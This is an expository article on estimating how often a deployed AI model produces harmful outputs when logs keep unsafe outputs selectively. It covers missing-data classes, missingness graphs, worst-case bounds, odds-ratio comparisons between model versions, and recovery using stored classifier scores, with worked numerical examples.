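# Estimating how often a deployed AI model causes harm from logs that record unsafe outputs selectively

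## What is a filtered log, and what would it mean to recover the harm rate from it?

A deployed AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, produces far more outputs than anyone stores or reads. The company that runs it keeps only some of them, and outputs that looked unsafe are often more or less likely to be kept than those that looked harmless. A *filtered log* is a record that contains only some of a model's outputs, selected by a rule that may depend on how unsafe they are. A regulator or the company itself usually wants to know the *harm rate*, the share of all outputs in a stated period that are harmful.

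Recovering the harm rate from a filtered log is a missing-data problem. The modern theory of such problems starts with *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. More recently, statisticians and computer scientists have drawn that process as a causal graph. They can sometimes use the graph to compute a rate even though recording was far from random, or to prove that the rate can't be computed.

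### The quantity to estimate

Harm needs a definition, and the definition has to stay fixed while the counting goes on. Given one, every output has a *harm verdict*, written Y: 1 if the output is harmful under the definition, 0 if it is not. An output has its verdict whether or not anyone ever looked at it, much as a sealed envelope has contents. The harm rate is then P(Y=1), the probability that an output drawn at random from the period has verdict 1. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, froze a written grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour before they measured it in ChatGPT traffic. Their rates are strictly rates of what those graders flag. (Graders make mistakes, but that is a separate problem from missing records.)

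The verdict concerns the output, regardless of what happened to the person who read it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, examines only the AI's responses and warns that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual user. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues measured risk and harm separately in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. They consider the second figure a probable lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

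The period over which the harm rate is measured matters. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it, although updates to the model's standing instructions complicate that comparison.

The harm rate also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 outputs, ten in each of 100,000 conversations, and 3,000 of the outputs are harmful. The rate per output is 0.3%. If each harmful output falls in a different conversation, 3% of conversations contain one, but if every output in 300 conversations is harmful, only 0.3% do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of the users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. These figures measure signs of distress in users, not whether the replies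 were harmful, but they show how much the rate of one phenomenon can vary with the unit. A rate per user also depends on how much each person uses the model, so it can rise while the model's behaviour stays the same. The harm rate here is always per output.

### How recording becomes selective

The most familiar way to produce a filtered log is to have a classifier score each output and store the ones that score high. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, harmful outputs will make up a much larger share of the log than of the traffic, but the log will still miss some of them. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to screen out conversations irrelevant to their topic before a larger model rated the rest. In validation, the screen removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

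Users also filter logs. They add a bad answer to the record when they report it, and they may delete a conversation that embarrasses or frightens them. Under the terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted consumer chat leaves the company's storage within 30 days, but a chat flagged by its safety systems may stay for up to two years. Feedback buttons can filter out harm too. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline, so a log built from thumbs-down ratings would under-record this kind of harm.

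Human reviewers are the last filter, and because their time is limited, they focus on what looks serious. IT Brief UK describes a monitoring system that OpenAI ran for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to people for review, and many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately attacking the system. The human verdicts therefore cover a small fraction of the sessions, selected because they looked bad, and some of those sessions were tests. Public incident databases are also selective. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that they preferentially capture high-visibility events, and recommends also logging near misses, the failures that someone caught before they took effect.

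A log can be selective even if no one has looked at safety. Williams and colleagues analysed a log of 1.3 million conversations that leaves out users who had not agreed to the use of their data, temporary chats, business and API traffic, and anything with a file attached. They say that their rates best describe this "filtered slice" of traffic. We cannot tell from the slice alone whether it contains more or less harm than the rest of the traffic.

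### A million outputs, ten thousand on file

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs in a month and the log keeps 10,000 of them. Reviewers judge every logged output and find 1,500 harmful, which is 15% of the log and 0.15% of all outputs. These percentages differ by a factor of 100, and neither is the harm rate unless some further assumption holds.

To see which assumption, write R for the *recording indicator*, which is 1 if the log holds an output's verdict and 0 if it does not. The harm rate is a sum of two parts:

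P(Y=1) = P(Y=1, R=1) + P(Y=1, R=0) = 0.0015 + P(Y=1, R=0)

We can calculate the first part from the log. The second is the harm among the 990,000 outputs with no recorded verdict. Quoting 0.15% as the harm rate sets this part to zero, which assumes that the filter caught every harmful output. A rate of 15% would mean that the dropped outputs are harmful as often as the kept ones, so another 148,500 harmful outputs went unrecorded. This is hard to believe, because the filter kept outputs that looked unsafe.

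We can also express the same choice using the *recording probability*, the chance that the log keeps an output given the things that influence recording. Statisticians call this a propensity score. Dividing the 1,500 recorded cases by the recording probability of a harmful output gives the total number of harmful outputs.

| Chance that the log keeps a harmful output | Harmful outputs in the month | Harm rate |
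|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 150,000 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 300,000 | 30% |

Every row fits the log exactly. The overall probability that an output is recorded is 1%, so in the 1% row harmful outputs are as likely to be recorded as harmless ones. If harmful outputs are more likely to be recorded than that, the log over-represents them and 15% is too high. They may instead be less likely to be recorded, because users delete the worst conversations, and then 15% is too low. If the verdicts are correct, the true harm rate can't be below the other figure, 0.15%.

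The example assumes that a trusted counter numbers all million outputs, including those for which no other record survives, because the log alone cannot establish the denominator. Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that the usual protections against tampering show that nobody altered a log, but not that the log is complete, since an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain.

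### Three classes of missing data

Rubin's classification sorts missing data by what the recording probability depends on.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance that an output is missing from the log depends on nothing relevant. This is the case if an operator stores one output in a hundred, chosen at random. The log is then a fair sample, and 15% is a sound estimate of the harm rate, subject only to sampling error.

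Data are *missing at random* if whether something is recorded depends only on variables that are always recorded. Suppose the operator stores a random 5% of outputs from its consumer app and a random 0.1% from its coding tool, and records the product name for all million outputs. The log overrepresents the consumer app, so its raw harmful share of 15% is misleading. But the log is a random sample within each product, so the analyst can estimate each product's harmful share and weight it by that product's share of all outputs. Social scientists and machine-learning researchers call this situation the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats it as a special case of missing data, and as missing at random when selection depends only on observed variables.

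Data are *missing not at random* if recording depends on values that are sometimes unrecorded. For example, if a user deletes a chat because the answer was harmful, the answer's harmfulness affects whether that harmfulness is recorded.

"Missing at random" does not mean that gaps fall at random in the everyday sense, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complained that statisticians had used the term inconsistently. Rubin defined it as a condition on particular events. The version above is a condition on whole variables, which Mohan and Pearl (2021), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, call v-MAR. They prefer it because an analyst who knows how the gaps arose can judge whether it holds, which is seldom possible with the event-based condition.

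Theodoro's experiments show how much the class matters. They concern the actions of AI agents, not harmful outputs, but the true count was known because the loss of records was simulated. The method estimated how many actions a set of three incomplete logs had missed, using the overlap between them. When records were lost individually and by chance, the method's 95% interval contained the true count in 95.2% of trials. When the loss was a fifth higher for operations that one of the logs could not record, the interval contained the true count in only 25.4% of trials. The intervals hardly widened, from about 39 actions to about 46, so an analyst would have had no warning that they had become unreliable.

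### What it means for a rate to be recoverable

A quantity is *recoverable*, or identifiable, if one can compute it from the distribution of what was recorded and the stated assumptions about recording, given unlimited data. Mohan, Pearl and Tian give an equivalent test that is easier to use in *Graphical Models for Inference with Missing Data*. The harm rate is recoverable exactly when it is the same in any two worlds that obey the assumptions and produce identical records. One pair of such worlds with different harm rates shows that it is not recoverable.

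More data does not solve this problem. If traffic in the example grew a hundredfold, the log would hold 1,000,000 outputs, 150,000 of them harmful. If the kept outputs behave like independent draws, the standard error on the 15% would shrink from about 0.36 percentage points to about 0.036. The analyst would then have a very precise estimate of the harmful share *within the log*, but would have learned nothing more about the outputs outside it. The UK Biobank, a health study that invited about nine million people and enrolled half a million, is a well-known example from epidemiology. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports that 11% of its participants smoked, against 19% of the general population. The large sample makes the 11% precise, but it still underestimates how many people smoke in the country.

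When a quantity is not recoverable, Mohan and Pearl write, "no algorithm, however smart" will produce a consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the true value as the data grow. Even when a rate is recoverable, a small log may give a very imprecise estimate of it. Recoverability also depends on the quantity and the assumptions, so the same log may be enough to recover the harm rate of the coding tool but not that of the consumer app.

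*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) shows that the distribution of the true values, which it calls the *target law*, equals the distribution of the fully recorded cases divided by their recording probability. The target law is so recoverable exactly when that probability is above zero and itself recoverable. The table above uses this division. (The *full law*, the joint distribution of the true values and the recording indicators, is harder to recover.) Whether the target law can be recovered therefore depends on what an analyst is prepared to assume about recording, and a graph is one way to write those assumptions down.

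### Drawing the recording process

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started, so the technical name is a directed acyclic graph. Mohan, Pearl and Tian adapted these graphs to missing data in 2013 and called the result a *missingness graph*. In a missingness graph, a partly recorded variable appears as three nodes: its true value Y, its recording indicator R, and the logged value Y\*. Y\* equals Y when R is 1 and is blank when R is 0.

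| Output | True verdict Y | Recording indicator R | Value in the log Y\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | blank |
| D | 0 | 0 | blank |

The analyst has only the last two columns, where C and D look the same. In the running example those columns come to three numbers: 0.15% of outputs have Y\* = 1, 0.85% have Y\* = 0, and 99% are blank. (Nabi and colleagues also write R = 1 for a recorded value. Mohan, Pearl and Tian write R = 0 for it, which is worth knowing before reading their formulas.)

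Since Y and R together determine Y\*, the graph always contains Y → Y\* ← R. Let X be the product an output came from, which is known for every output. X influences how often outputs are harmful, so the graph also contains X → Y. Under the lottery, no arrow enters R. The quotas by product add X → R, and users deleting harmful chats adds Y → R. Mohan and Pearl illustrate the same three graphs with a school survey of pupils' weight, in which answers are missing because some pupils lose the questionnaire, because teenagers refuse to answer, or because obese pupils don't report their weight.

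An arrow means that one variable may influence another, though the influence may turn out to be weak or absent. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct effect. Nabi and colleagues note that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables places no restriction on the data. Leaving out Y → R means assuming that the verdict has no direct effect on whether the log keeps it. The graph also needs to show hidden causes. If some unrecorded feature of the conversation affects both harm and recording, this is usually drawn as a double-headed arrow between Y and R.

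The analyst uses the graph to find which variables are independent, meaning that they carry no information about each other, perhaps after holding something fixed. The method is called d-separation, and Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) is a short primer on it. A path is any run of arrows connecting two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. If every path between two nodes is closed, the variables are independent. A path through a go-between, A → B → C, or through a common cause, A ← B → C, is open until one *conditions* on B, that is, compares only cases that share a value of B. If two arrowheads meet at B, as in A → B ← C, then B is called a *collider*, and the path is closed until one conditions on B or on anything that B influences.

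Munafò and colleagues explain the rule about colliders with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins land independently, but someone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other landed heads.

A filtered log can make unrelated properties look related. Suppose that 10% of outputs are harmful, 10% are slow, the two are unrelated, and the log keeps any output that is harmful or slow. Out of 1,000 outputs, 10 are both, 90 are only harmful and 90 are only slow, so the log keeps 190. Only 10 of the 100 slow outputs in the log are harmful, compared with all 90 of the others. An analyst who had only the log would wrongly conclude that slowness protects against harm, because using only logged outputs means conditioning on R = 1 (the output was logged), and R is a common effect of harm and slowness. Munafò and colleagues found what looks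 like the same effect in real data. In a large British birth cohort, a genetic score for smoking had no detectable association with the mothers' education (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no association). The odds ratio was 1.20 in a subgroup selected for having complete DNA samples, where non-smokers and educated mothers were over-represented.

In the log with quotas by product, two paths join Y and R. The path Y ← X → R closes once the analyst holds the product fixed, and the path Y → Y\* ← R is already closed because Y\* is a collider and the analyst has not conditioned on it. Y and R are therefore independent given X, so within a product, unrecorded outputs are harmful as often as recorded ones. The weighting by product relied on this. Where users delete harmful chats, the arrow Y → R joins Y and R directly. That path has no middle node, so the analyst can't close it by holding a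 variable fixed.

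## Why does the log alone fail when harm itself affects recording?

The arrow Y → R, from the harm verdict directly to the recording indicator, applies when users delete harmful chats from the log or report answers because they were harmful. It also applies when a classifier stores unsafe-looking outputs and nobody kept its scores.

In the simplest case, Y and R are the only variables apart from the logged value Y\*. Two numbers then describe the filter completely: *a*, the chance that it keeps a harmful output, and *b*, the chance that it keeps a harmless one. The graph allows *a* and *b* to differ by any amount.

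### Two worlds with the same log

Here are two ways in which the month of 1,000,000 outputs could have gone.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmless outputs | 998,000 | 985,000 |
| Chance of keeping a harmful output (a) | 75% | 10% |
| Chance of keeping a harmless output (b) | 0.852% | 0.863% |
| Harmful outputs in the log | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless outputs in the log | 8,500 | 8,500 |
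| Outputs with no recorded verdict | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| **Harm rate** | **0.2%** | **1.5%** |

In World A the filter catches most of the harm. In World B it misses nine harmful outputs in ten, and harm is seven and a half times as common. The logs are the same. (The values of b are rounded. They are 8,500/998,000 and 8,500/985,000.)

Both worlds are consistent with the graph and produce identical logs, but their harm rates differ, so the harm rate is not recoverable from the log. Any estimation method that uses only the log gives the same answer in both worlds and is therefore wrong in at least one of them.

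The two filters record almost the same fraction of harmless outputs, b, because there are so many harmless outputs that making 13,000 of them harmful barely changes it. An engineer who knew b to the nearest tenth of a percentage point still could not tell the two worlds apart. The analyst needs to know a, which depends on how many harmful outputs the log missed.

Any harm rate p from 0.15% to 99.15%, not just the rates in these two worlds, produces the same log if a = 0.0015/p and b = 0.0085/(1−p). At p = 15%, both a and b equal 1%, so harm has no effect on recording. We therefore can't even tell from the log whether harm affects recording (the arrow Y → R).

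*On Handling Self-masking and Other Hard Missing Data Problems* (Mohan, 2018) gives a similar example with one yes-or-no variable. Half of its values are missing, 30% of all cases show a 0, and 20% show a 1. If only 1s go missing, the true share of 0s is 30%. If only 0s go missing, it is 80%. Adding more variables to the graph does not solve this problem, although a suitable extra signal in the data sometimes can.

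### Why more data cannot separate the worlds

Each output is recorded as harmful, recorded as harmless, or left blank. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.15%, 0.85% and 99% in both World A and World B. Any particular log, of any length, is therefore equally probable in both worlds.

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking World A is three times as likely as World B. Bayes' rule still gives odds of three to one after a million outputs, or a billion, so the log does not change the analyst's opinion about which world is real.

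Econometricians separate this kind of problem from ordinary sampling error. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the distinction to a 1949 paper by Tjalling Koopmans, who asked what would still be uncertain if the researcher already knew the exact distribution of the observations. Manski concludes that only better data can help. For a filtered log, that could mean verdicts on some of the outputs the filter dropped.

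### The worst-case bounds

The log does rule out some harm rates. Write q for the harmful share of the 990,000 unrecorded outputs. Then

P(Y=1) = 0.0015 + q × 0.99

The log contains everything needed to calculate the harm rate except q, which must be between 0 and 1. The harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.15% (if q is 0) to 99.15% (if q is 1). In World A, q is about 0.05%, and in World B it is about 1.4%.

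These are *worst-case bounds*, which Manski introduced for missing outcomes in 1989. The distance between them always equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 99 percentage points. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the original application, a study of whether homeless people had found a home six months after interviewers first met them. The interviewers could trace only some of these people, and whether they could trace someone might well depend on whether that person had found a home.

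The bounds are also *sharp*, meaning that no narrower interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate without a further assumption. An interval can be valid without being sharp. For example, 0% to 100% contains any rate but is useless. The recipe for a and b above proves sharpness by showing that every value inside the interval could be the true rate. At the bottom end, a = 1, so the filter caught every harmful output. At the top end, b = 1, so it caught every harmless output and all 990,000 blanks are harmful. Beyond either end, the recipe would need a probability above 1.

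Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, reach the same bounds by a route that makes the difficulty easy to see. Their example is a company whose customers leave a rating only after some experiences. The number of outputs of each kind is the number recorded divided by the chance of recording, and the shares have to add up to the whole. In the running example this gives

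0.0015/a + 0.0085/b = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns. Each solution with a and b between 0 and 1 is a possible filter, and the first term, 0.0015/a, is the corresponding harm rate. Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest harm rates over all the solutions.

Bounds this wide can still be useful. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Many researchers still prefer an assumption that gives a single number. For a harm rate, the upper bound of 99.15% is worthless, since nobody believes that almost everything the filter dropped was harmful. But the lower bound holds whatever the filter did, so if a regulator has set a limit of 0.1%, the log is enough to show that the model exceeds it. If the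 limit is 1%, the log is not enough to determine whether the model complies, because it does in World A but not in World B.

Epidemiologists faced almost the same problem in the spring of 2020. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) reports that by 6 April about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test. With no assumption about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places. Testing many more people would have narrowed them only slowly. Similarly, an operator with a filtered log who stored and reviewed ten times as many outputs, 100,000 a month, would still face bounds 90 percentage points apart.

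### Logs that do not count what they dropped

The worst-case bounds use the number of dropped outputs, 990,000, which some logs don't include. A *counted log* includes it because the system counts each output it drops. A *truncated log* contains nothing about dropped outputs, so its owner knows only that 15% of 10,000 records are harmful.

Research on selection bias usually starts from truncated data. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) write S = 1 for a case that entered the data, and assume that the analyst sees only how the variables are distributed among such cases. Two worlds now have to match only on the selected data, and not on how much is missing, so more worlds fit what the analyst sees.

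Bareinboim and colleagues prove non-recoverability by comparing two worlds that produce the same selected data but have different true rates. In the first, half of all cases have the outcome, and selection includes a share α of those cases and a share β of the rest, so the outcome makes up α/(α+β) of the selected data. In the second, selection does not depend on the outcome, and the true rate is α/(α+β). With α = 90% and β = 10%, the outcome appears in 90% of selected cases in both worlds, but its true rate is 50% in the first and 90% in the second. They also show that the selected data alone cannot yield an outcome's true rate whenever the outcome influences selection, either directly or through a chain of other variables.

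For the running example, truncation removes both bounds. The 10,000 records might come from a billion outputs of which only the 1,500 on file were harmful, or from a billion of which only the 8,500 on file were harmless. Any harm rate strictly between 0% and 100% fits. Counting the dropped outputs takes little effort and gives the analyst the useful lower bound of 0.15%. It does not make the harm rate recoverable under Y → R, because World A and World B also have the same number of dropped outputs.

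A count helps more when the verdict has no direct effect on recording. Suppose the filter works by product quotas, and the log holds 5,000 outputs from a consumer app, 20% of them harmful, and 5,000 from a coding tool, 10% of them harmful. Even a truncated log then gives both percentages correctly, but the overall harm rate could be anywhere between 10% and 20%, depending on each product's share of all outputs. If a separate counter shows 100,000 outputs from the app and 900,000 from the tool, the rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%. Bareinboim and colleagues call such totals external data, and give the example of an age distribution from a census. If the verdict directly affected recording (Y → R), the same counters would not help in this way, because the log would no longer be a fair sample within each product.

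### How much likelier is the filter to keep harm?

An analyst who can't recover the harm rate can still work out what it would be under each assumption about the filter. Let *h* be the harmful share of the log, here 15%, and let *k* = a/b be the number of times likelier the filter is to keep a harmful output than a harmless one. There were 1,500/a harmful outputs and 8,500/b harmless ones. Dividing the harmful outputs by the total and multiplying top and bottom by a gives

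harm rate = h / (h + (1−h)k)

The formula needs only the log's own percentage and k, so it works for truncated logs too.

| k | Harm rate | Harmful outputs per million | Chance that the log keeps a harmful output, if it kept 1% of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 150,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.73% | 17,341 | 8.65% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1,762 | 85.15% |

The value of k is about 88 in World A and about 12 in World B. When k is well above 1, the harm rate is roughly proportional to 1/k, so an analyst who is unsure of k by a factor of ten is unsure of the harm rate by about the same factor.

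A counted log limits k because the total number of outputs is known. The highest possible k occurs if the filter keeps all 1,500 harmful outputs. The other 998,500 outputs are then harmless, and the filter kept 8,500 of them, or 0.851%. Dividing 100% by 0.851% gives about 117, so k cannot be higher. A k of 1,000 would imply about 176 harmful outputs in the month, but the log already contains 1,500. A truncated log cannot rule out a k of 1,000 because the total is unknown. The lowest possible k is about 1/661, which occurs if the filter keeps every harmless output. These limits on k are equivalent to the worst-case bounds.

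Anyone who can defend a narrower range for k gets a narrower range for the harm rate:

| Assumption about k | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| None, but the total is known | 0.15% to 99.15% |
| At least 1 | 0.15% to 15% |
| Between 10 and 100 | 0.18% to 1.73% |
| Exactly 30 | 0.58% |

Each step down such a table requires a stronger assumption, which leaves less reason to believe the conclusion. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. It is easy to believe that k is at least 1 when the classifier is better than chance. It is harder to believe if users can also delete their worst conversations, because deletion lowers k while the classifier raises it. The assumption that k is exactly 30 would need evidence from outside the log.

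Manski and Molinari made the equivalent of the "at least 1" assumption about COVID-19 tests. Doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so infection was presumably at least as common among the tested as among everyone else. This assumption narrowed the bounds on the infection rate to 0.1% to 51.7% in Illinois and 0.3% to 51.0% in Italy. The upper bounds stayed high because the tests were unreliable, and the calculation allowed for up to 40% of people who tested negative to be infected.

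Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that with this allowance no data could bring the upper bound below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead assumed that a test detects between 70% and 95% of infections, kept the assumption that infected people were at least as likely to get tested, and obtained much tighter bounds. By mid-April these bounds put the share of infected Italians who died well above the figure for influenza, when many people were speculating that the two were similar. Similarly, an allowance for grading errors that looks modest among the 8,500 outputs judged harmless can largely determine the estimated harm rate when the analyst extends it to the 990,000 outputs that nobody judged.

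Stoye also measures selectivity using odds instead of probabilities. The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The two measures nearly agree when a filter keeps few outputs of either kind, but they diverge when it keeps most of the harmful ones. If the odds of being kept are 10 times higher for harmful outputs, the running example has a harm rate of 1.87%, close to the 1.73% for k = 10. If they are 100 times higher, the rate is 0.32%, almost twice the 0.18% for k = 100. An engineer who says that harmful outputs are "a hundred times likelier" to reach the log should therefore say whether that figure compares odds or probabilities.

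### What survives: comparing two versions of a model

The log can't give the harm rate, but it can sometimes show whether a new version of the model produces harmful outputs more often than the old one. Let X now be the model version, and suppose that the graph is X → Y → R, so that the version influences how often outputs are harmful and recording depends only on harm. Because there is no arrow from X to R, the chance that the filter records a harmful output is the same for both versions, as is the chance that it records a harmless one.

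| | Harmful records | Harmless records | Odds of harm in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,500 | 8,500 | 0.176 |
| New version | 3,000 | 8,450 | 0.355 |

The *odds ratio* is 0.355/0.176, or about 2.01. This is also the odds ratio among all outputs, recorded or not. The filter multiplies the number of harmful outputs by a and the number of harmless ones by b, so the odds of harm in the log are k = a/b times the true odds. Both versions have the same k, so it cancels in the ratio.

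The calculation uses no traffic totals, so it works for truncated logs. It also gives the right answer without our knowing whether the filter is the one from World A or World B. In World A, the old version's harm rate was 0.2% and the new version's is about 0.4%. In World B, the rates are 1.5% and about 3.0%. The odds ratio is 2.01 in both cases. If the records behave like independent draws, a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.88 to 2.16, and a larger log would narrow it.

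Medical researchers have relied on this property for decades. In a case-control study, they compare people who already have a disease with people who do not, and they deliberately recruit a far larger share of the sick than of the healthy. Such a study can show how strongly an exposure such as smoking is associated with the disease, but not how common the disease is. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, credit the result to work going back to Jerome Cornfield in 1951. In graphical terms, they show that selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged if it is independent of the exposure once the outcome is known, or independent of the outcome once the exposure is known.

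If recording depends only on harm, the recorded harmful outputs are a fair sample of all harmful outputs, so an analyst can also use them to estimate the make-up of the harm. Of the 4,500 recorded harmful outputs, 3,000 came from the new version, so about two-thirds of all harmful outputs from the two versions did too. An analyst could estimate the share of harmful outputs that gave dangerous medical advice in the same way, provided that the filter was equally likely to keep each type of harm. That condition is hard to meet, because classifiers often catch some types much more easily than others.

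An odds ratio also leaves out the size of the change. The harm rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points under the World A filter and by about 1.5 points under the World B filter, a difference that could matter a great deal to a regulator. An odds ratio of 2 implies a doubled harm rate only if harm is rare. If the filter ignored harm (k = 1), the rates would be 15% and 26.2%, a rise of only 75%. Bareinboim and Pearl note that knowing how the traffic divides between the versions is enough to recover both the ratio of the rates and their difference, because the version then gives extra information about the unrecorded outputs.

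### When the filter changes

All this depends on the missing arrow from X to R. If the new version came with a new filter, k no longer cancels, and

odds ratio in the log = true odds ratio × (k for the new version / k for the old version)

Suppose the company improved its classifier on the day it released the new model, so that the log now keeps 20% of harmful outputs, up from 10%, and the same share of harmless ones as before. The 3,000 harmful records then represent 15,000 harmful outputs, the same number as for the old version. The true odds ratio is about 1.01, so the new model produces harmful outputs about as often as the old one, and the apparent doubling of harm comes entirely from the better classifier.

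The change can also go the other way. If the new version writes harmful answers that look more innocent, the same classifier code might keep only 5% of them. The 3,000 records would then represent 60,000 harmful outputs, and the true odds ratio would be about 4.02. The comparison needs an unchanged filter in the sense that a and b, or at least k, stay the same, and identical software does not guarantee either. User reports also affect what gets recorded, and users may report problems more eagerly in the weeks after a release, when they are paying attention to the new model.

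*Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) deals with the same structure in road accidents. It shows that the odds ratio cannot be recovered once both the exposure and the outcome affect which cases enter the data. In the graph, R then has arrows from both X and Y, which makes it a collider, and an analyst who looks only at the log conditions on it.

The odds ratio is still right after a change to the filter if k stays the same. This happens, for example, if the company doubles its storage budget and keeps twice as many harmful and twice as many harmless outputs. The graph would still contain the arrow X → R, because an arrow cannot show that both recording probabilities rose by the same factor.

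Partial knowledge of the change can give the direction of the error. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that when an exposure and an outcome both make selection more likely, and their combined effect is no stronger than their separate effects would predict, the odds ratio in the selected data is no higher than the true one. Suppose the old filter kept 75% of harmful outputs and 0.852% of harmless ones, as in World A, and the company then lowered the score at which the classifier stores an output. The share of harmless outputs stored might double to 1.70%. The share of harmful ones cannot double from 75%, but it might rise to 90%. The k for the new version is then 0.6 times the k for the old one, and the odds ratio of 2.01 in the log corresponds to a true odds ratio of about 3.35. An analyst who knew only that the lower threshold had raised b by a larger factor than a could not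 calculate the 3.35, but could safely report that the odds of harm had at least doubled.

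## Is the rate recoverable if the filter acts on a score that is kept?

World A and World B looked the same because the log contained nothing about the 990,000 dropped outputs except their number. Many filters use a classifier that gives every output a *score*, S, which is higher the more unsafe the output looks. The system then uses the score to decide whether to keep the output. A score takes up far less space than a conversation, so an operator can store the score of every output, including those it drops. If the operator does this and nothing else influences the decision, the harm rate is recoverable, even though the filter is much more likely to keep harmful outputs than harmless ones.

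### From the graph to a formula

The graph is now Y → S → R. Because the classifier scores the text of an output and not its verdict, one could also draw the text as a common cause, Y ← text → S → R. In both graphs, the path from harm to recording passes through S and leaves it by the arrow into R, so holding S fixed closes the path. Among outputs with the same score, the filter is therefore equally likely to keep harmful and harmless ones.

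The derivation takes four lines. Every output has one score, so the harm rate is the sum, over all scores s, of the share of outputs that have that score and are harmful:

P(Y=1) = Σₛ P(Y=1, S=s)

Each term is the share of outputs with score s, multiplied by the harmful share among them:

P(Y=1) = Σₛ P(Y=1 | S=s) P(S=s)

The analyst can't compute P(Y=1 | S=s) yet, because it covers outputs with no recorded verdict. But Y and R are independent once S is fixed, so the recorded outputs with a given score are harmful as often as all outputs with that score:

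P(Y=1) = Σₛ P(Y=1 | S=s, R=1) P(S=s)

Finally, the log shows the true verdict whenever R is 1, so the logged value can replace it:

P(Y=1) = Σₛ P(Y\*=1 | S=s, R=1) P(S=s)

Both factors on the right-hand side can now be obtained from the logs, the first from the reviewed outputs and the second from the stored scores of all one million outputs.

Only the third line uses the graph. Mohan and Pearl go through the same steps for their school survey, with the pupil's age in place of the score, and show that the third step becomes impossible if obesity itself makes pupils withhold their weight. They also point out that pupils who gave no weight still contribute to the answer, because their ages help determine the size of each age group. The scores of the 990,000 dropped outputs contribute in the same way.

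Medical statisticians call this adjustment the Begg and Greenes method. According to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, the method takes the proportion of people with a condition among those whose diagnosis doctors verified, and uses it to calculate the expected number of cases among unverified people with the same test result.

The classifier does not have to be accurate. A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of harm, because the share of outputs that are harmful at each score comes from the reviewers' verdicts. A poor classifier can make the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

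### Three score bands

Suppose the operator in the running example sorts the scores into three bands and keeps a random sample of the outputs in each. The log still holds 10,000 outputs, 1,500 of them harmful.

| Score band | Outputs | Kept | Harmful among the kept | Harmful share | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,450 | 29% | 1,450 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 4,000 | 48 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
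| Low | 895,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 1,790 |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **10,000** | **1,500** | | **4,440** |

The estimated harm rate is 0.444%. Weighting each harmful record by one divided by its recording probability gives the same answer. The filter keeps every high-band output, one in 25 from the middle band and one in 895 from the low band, so a harmful record from those bands counts 1, 25 or 895 times, respectively.

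The filter kept about 34% of harmful outputs and 0.85% of harmless ones, so the ratio k from the last section is about 40. Without the scores, the log was compatible with any k up to about 117.

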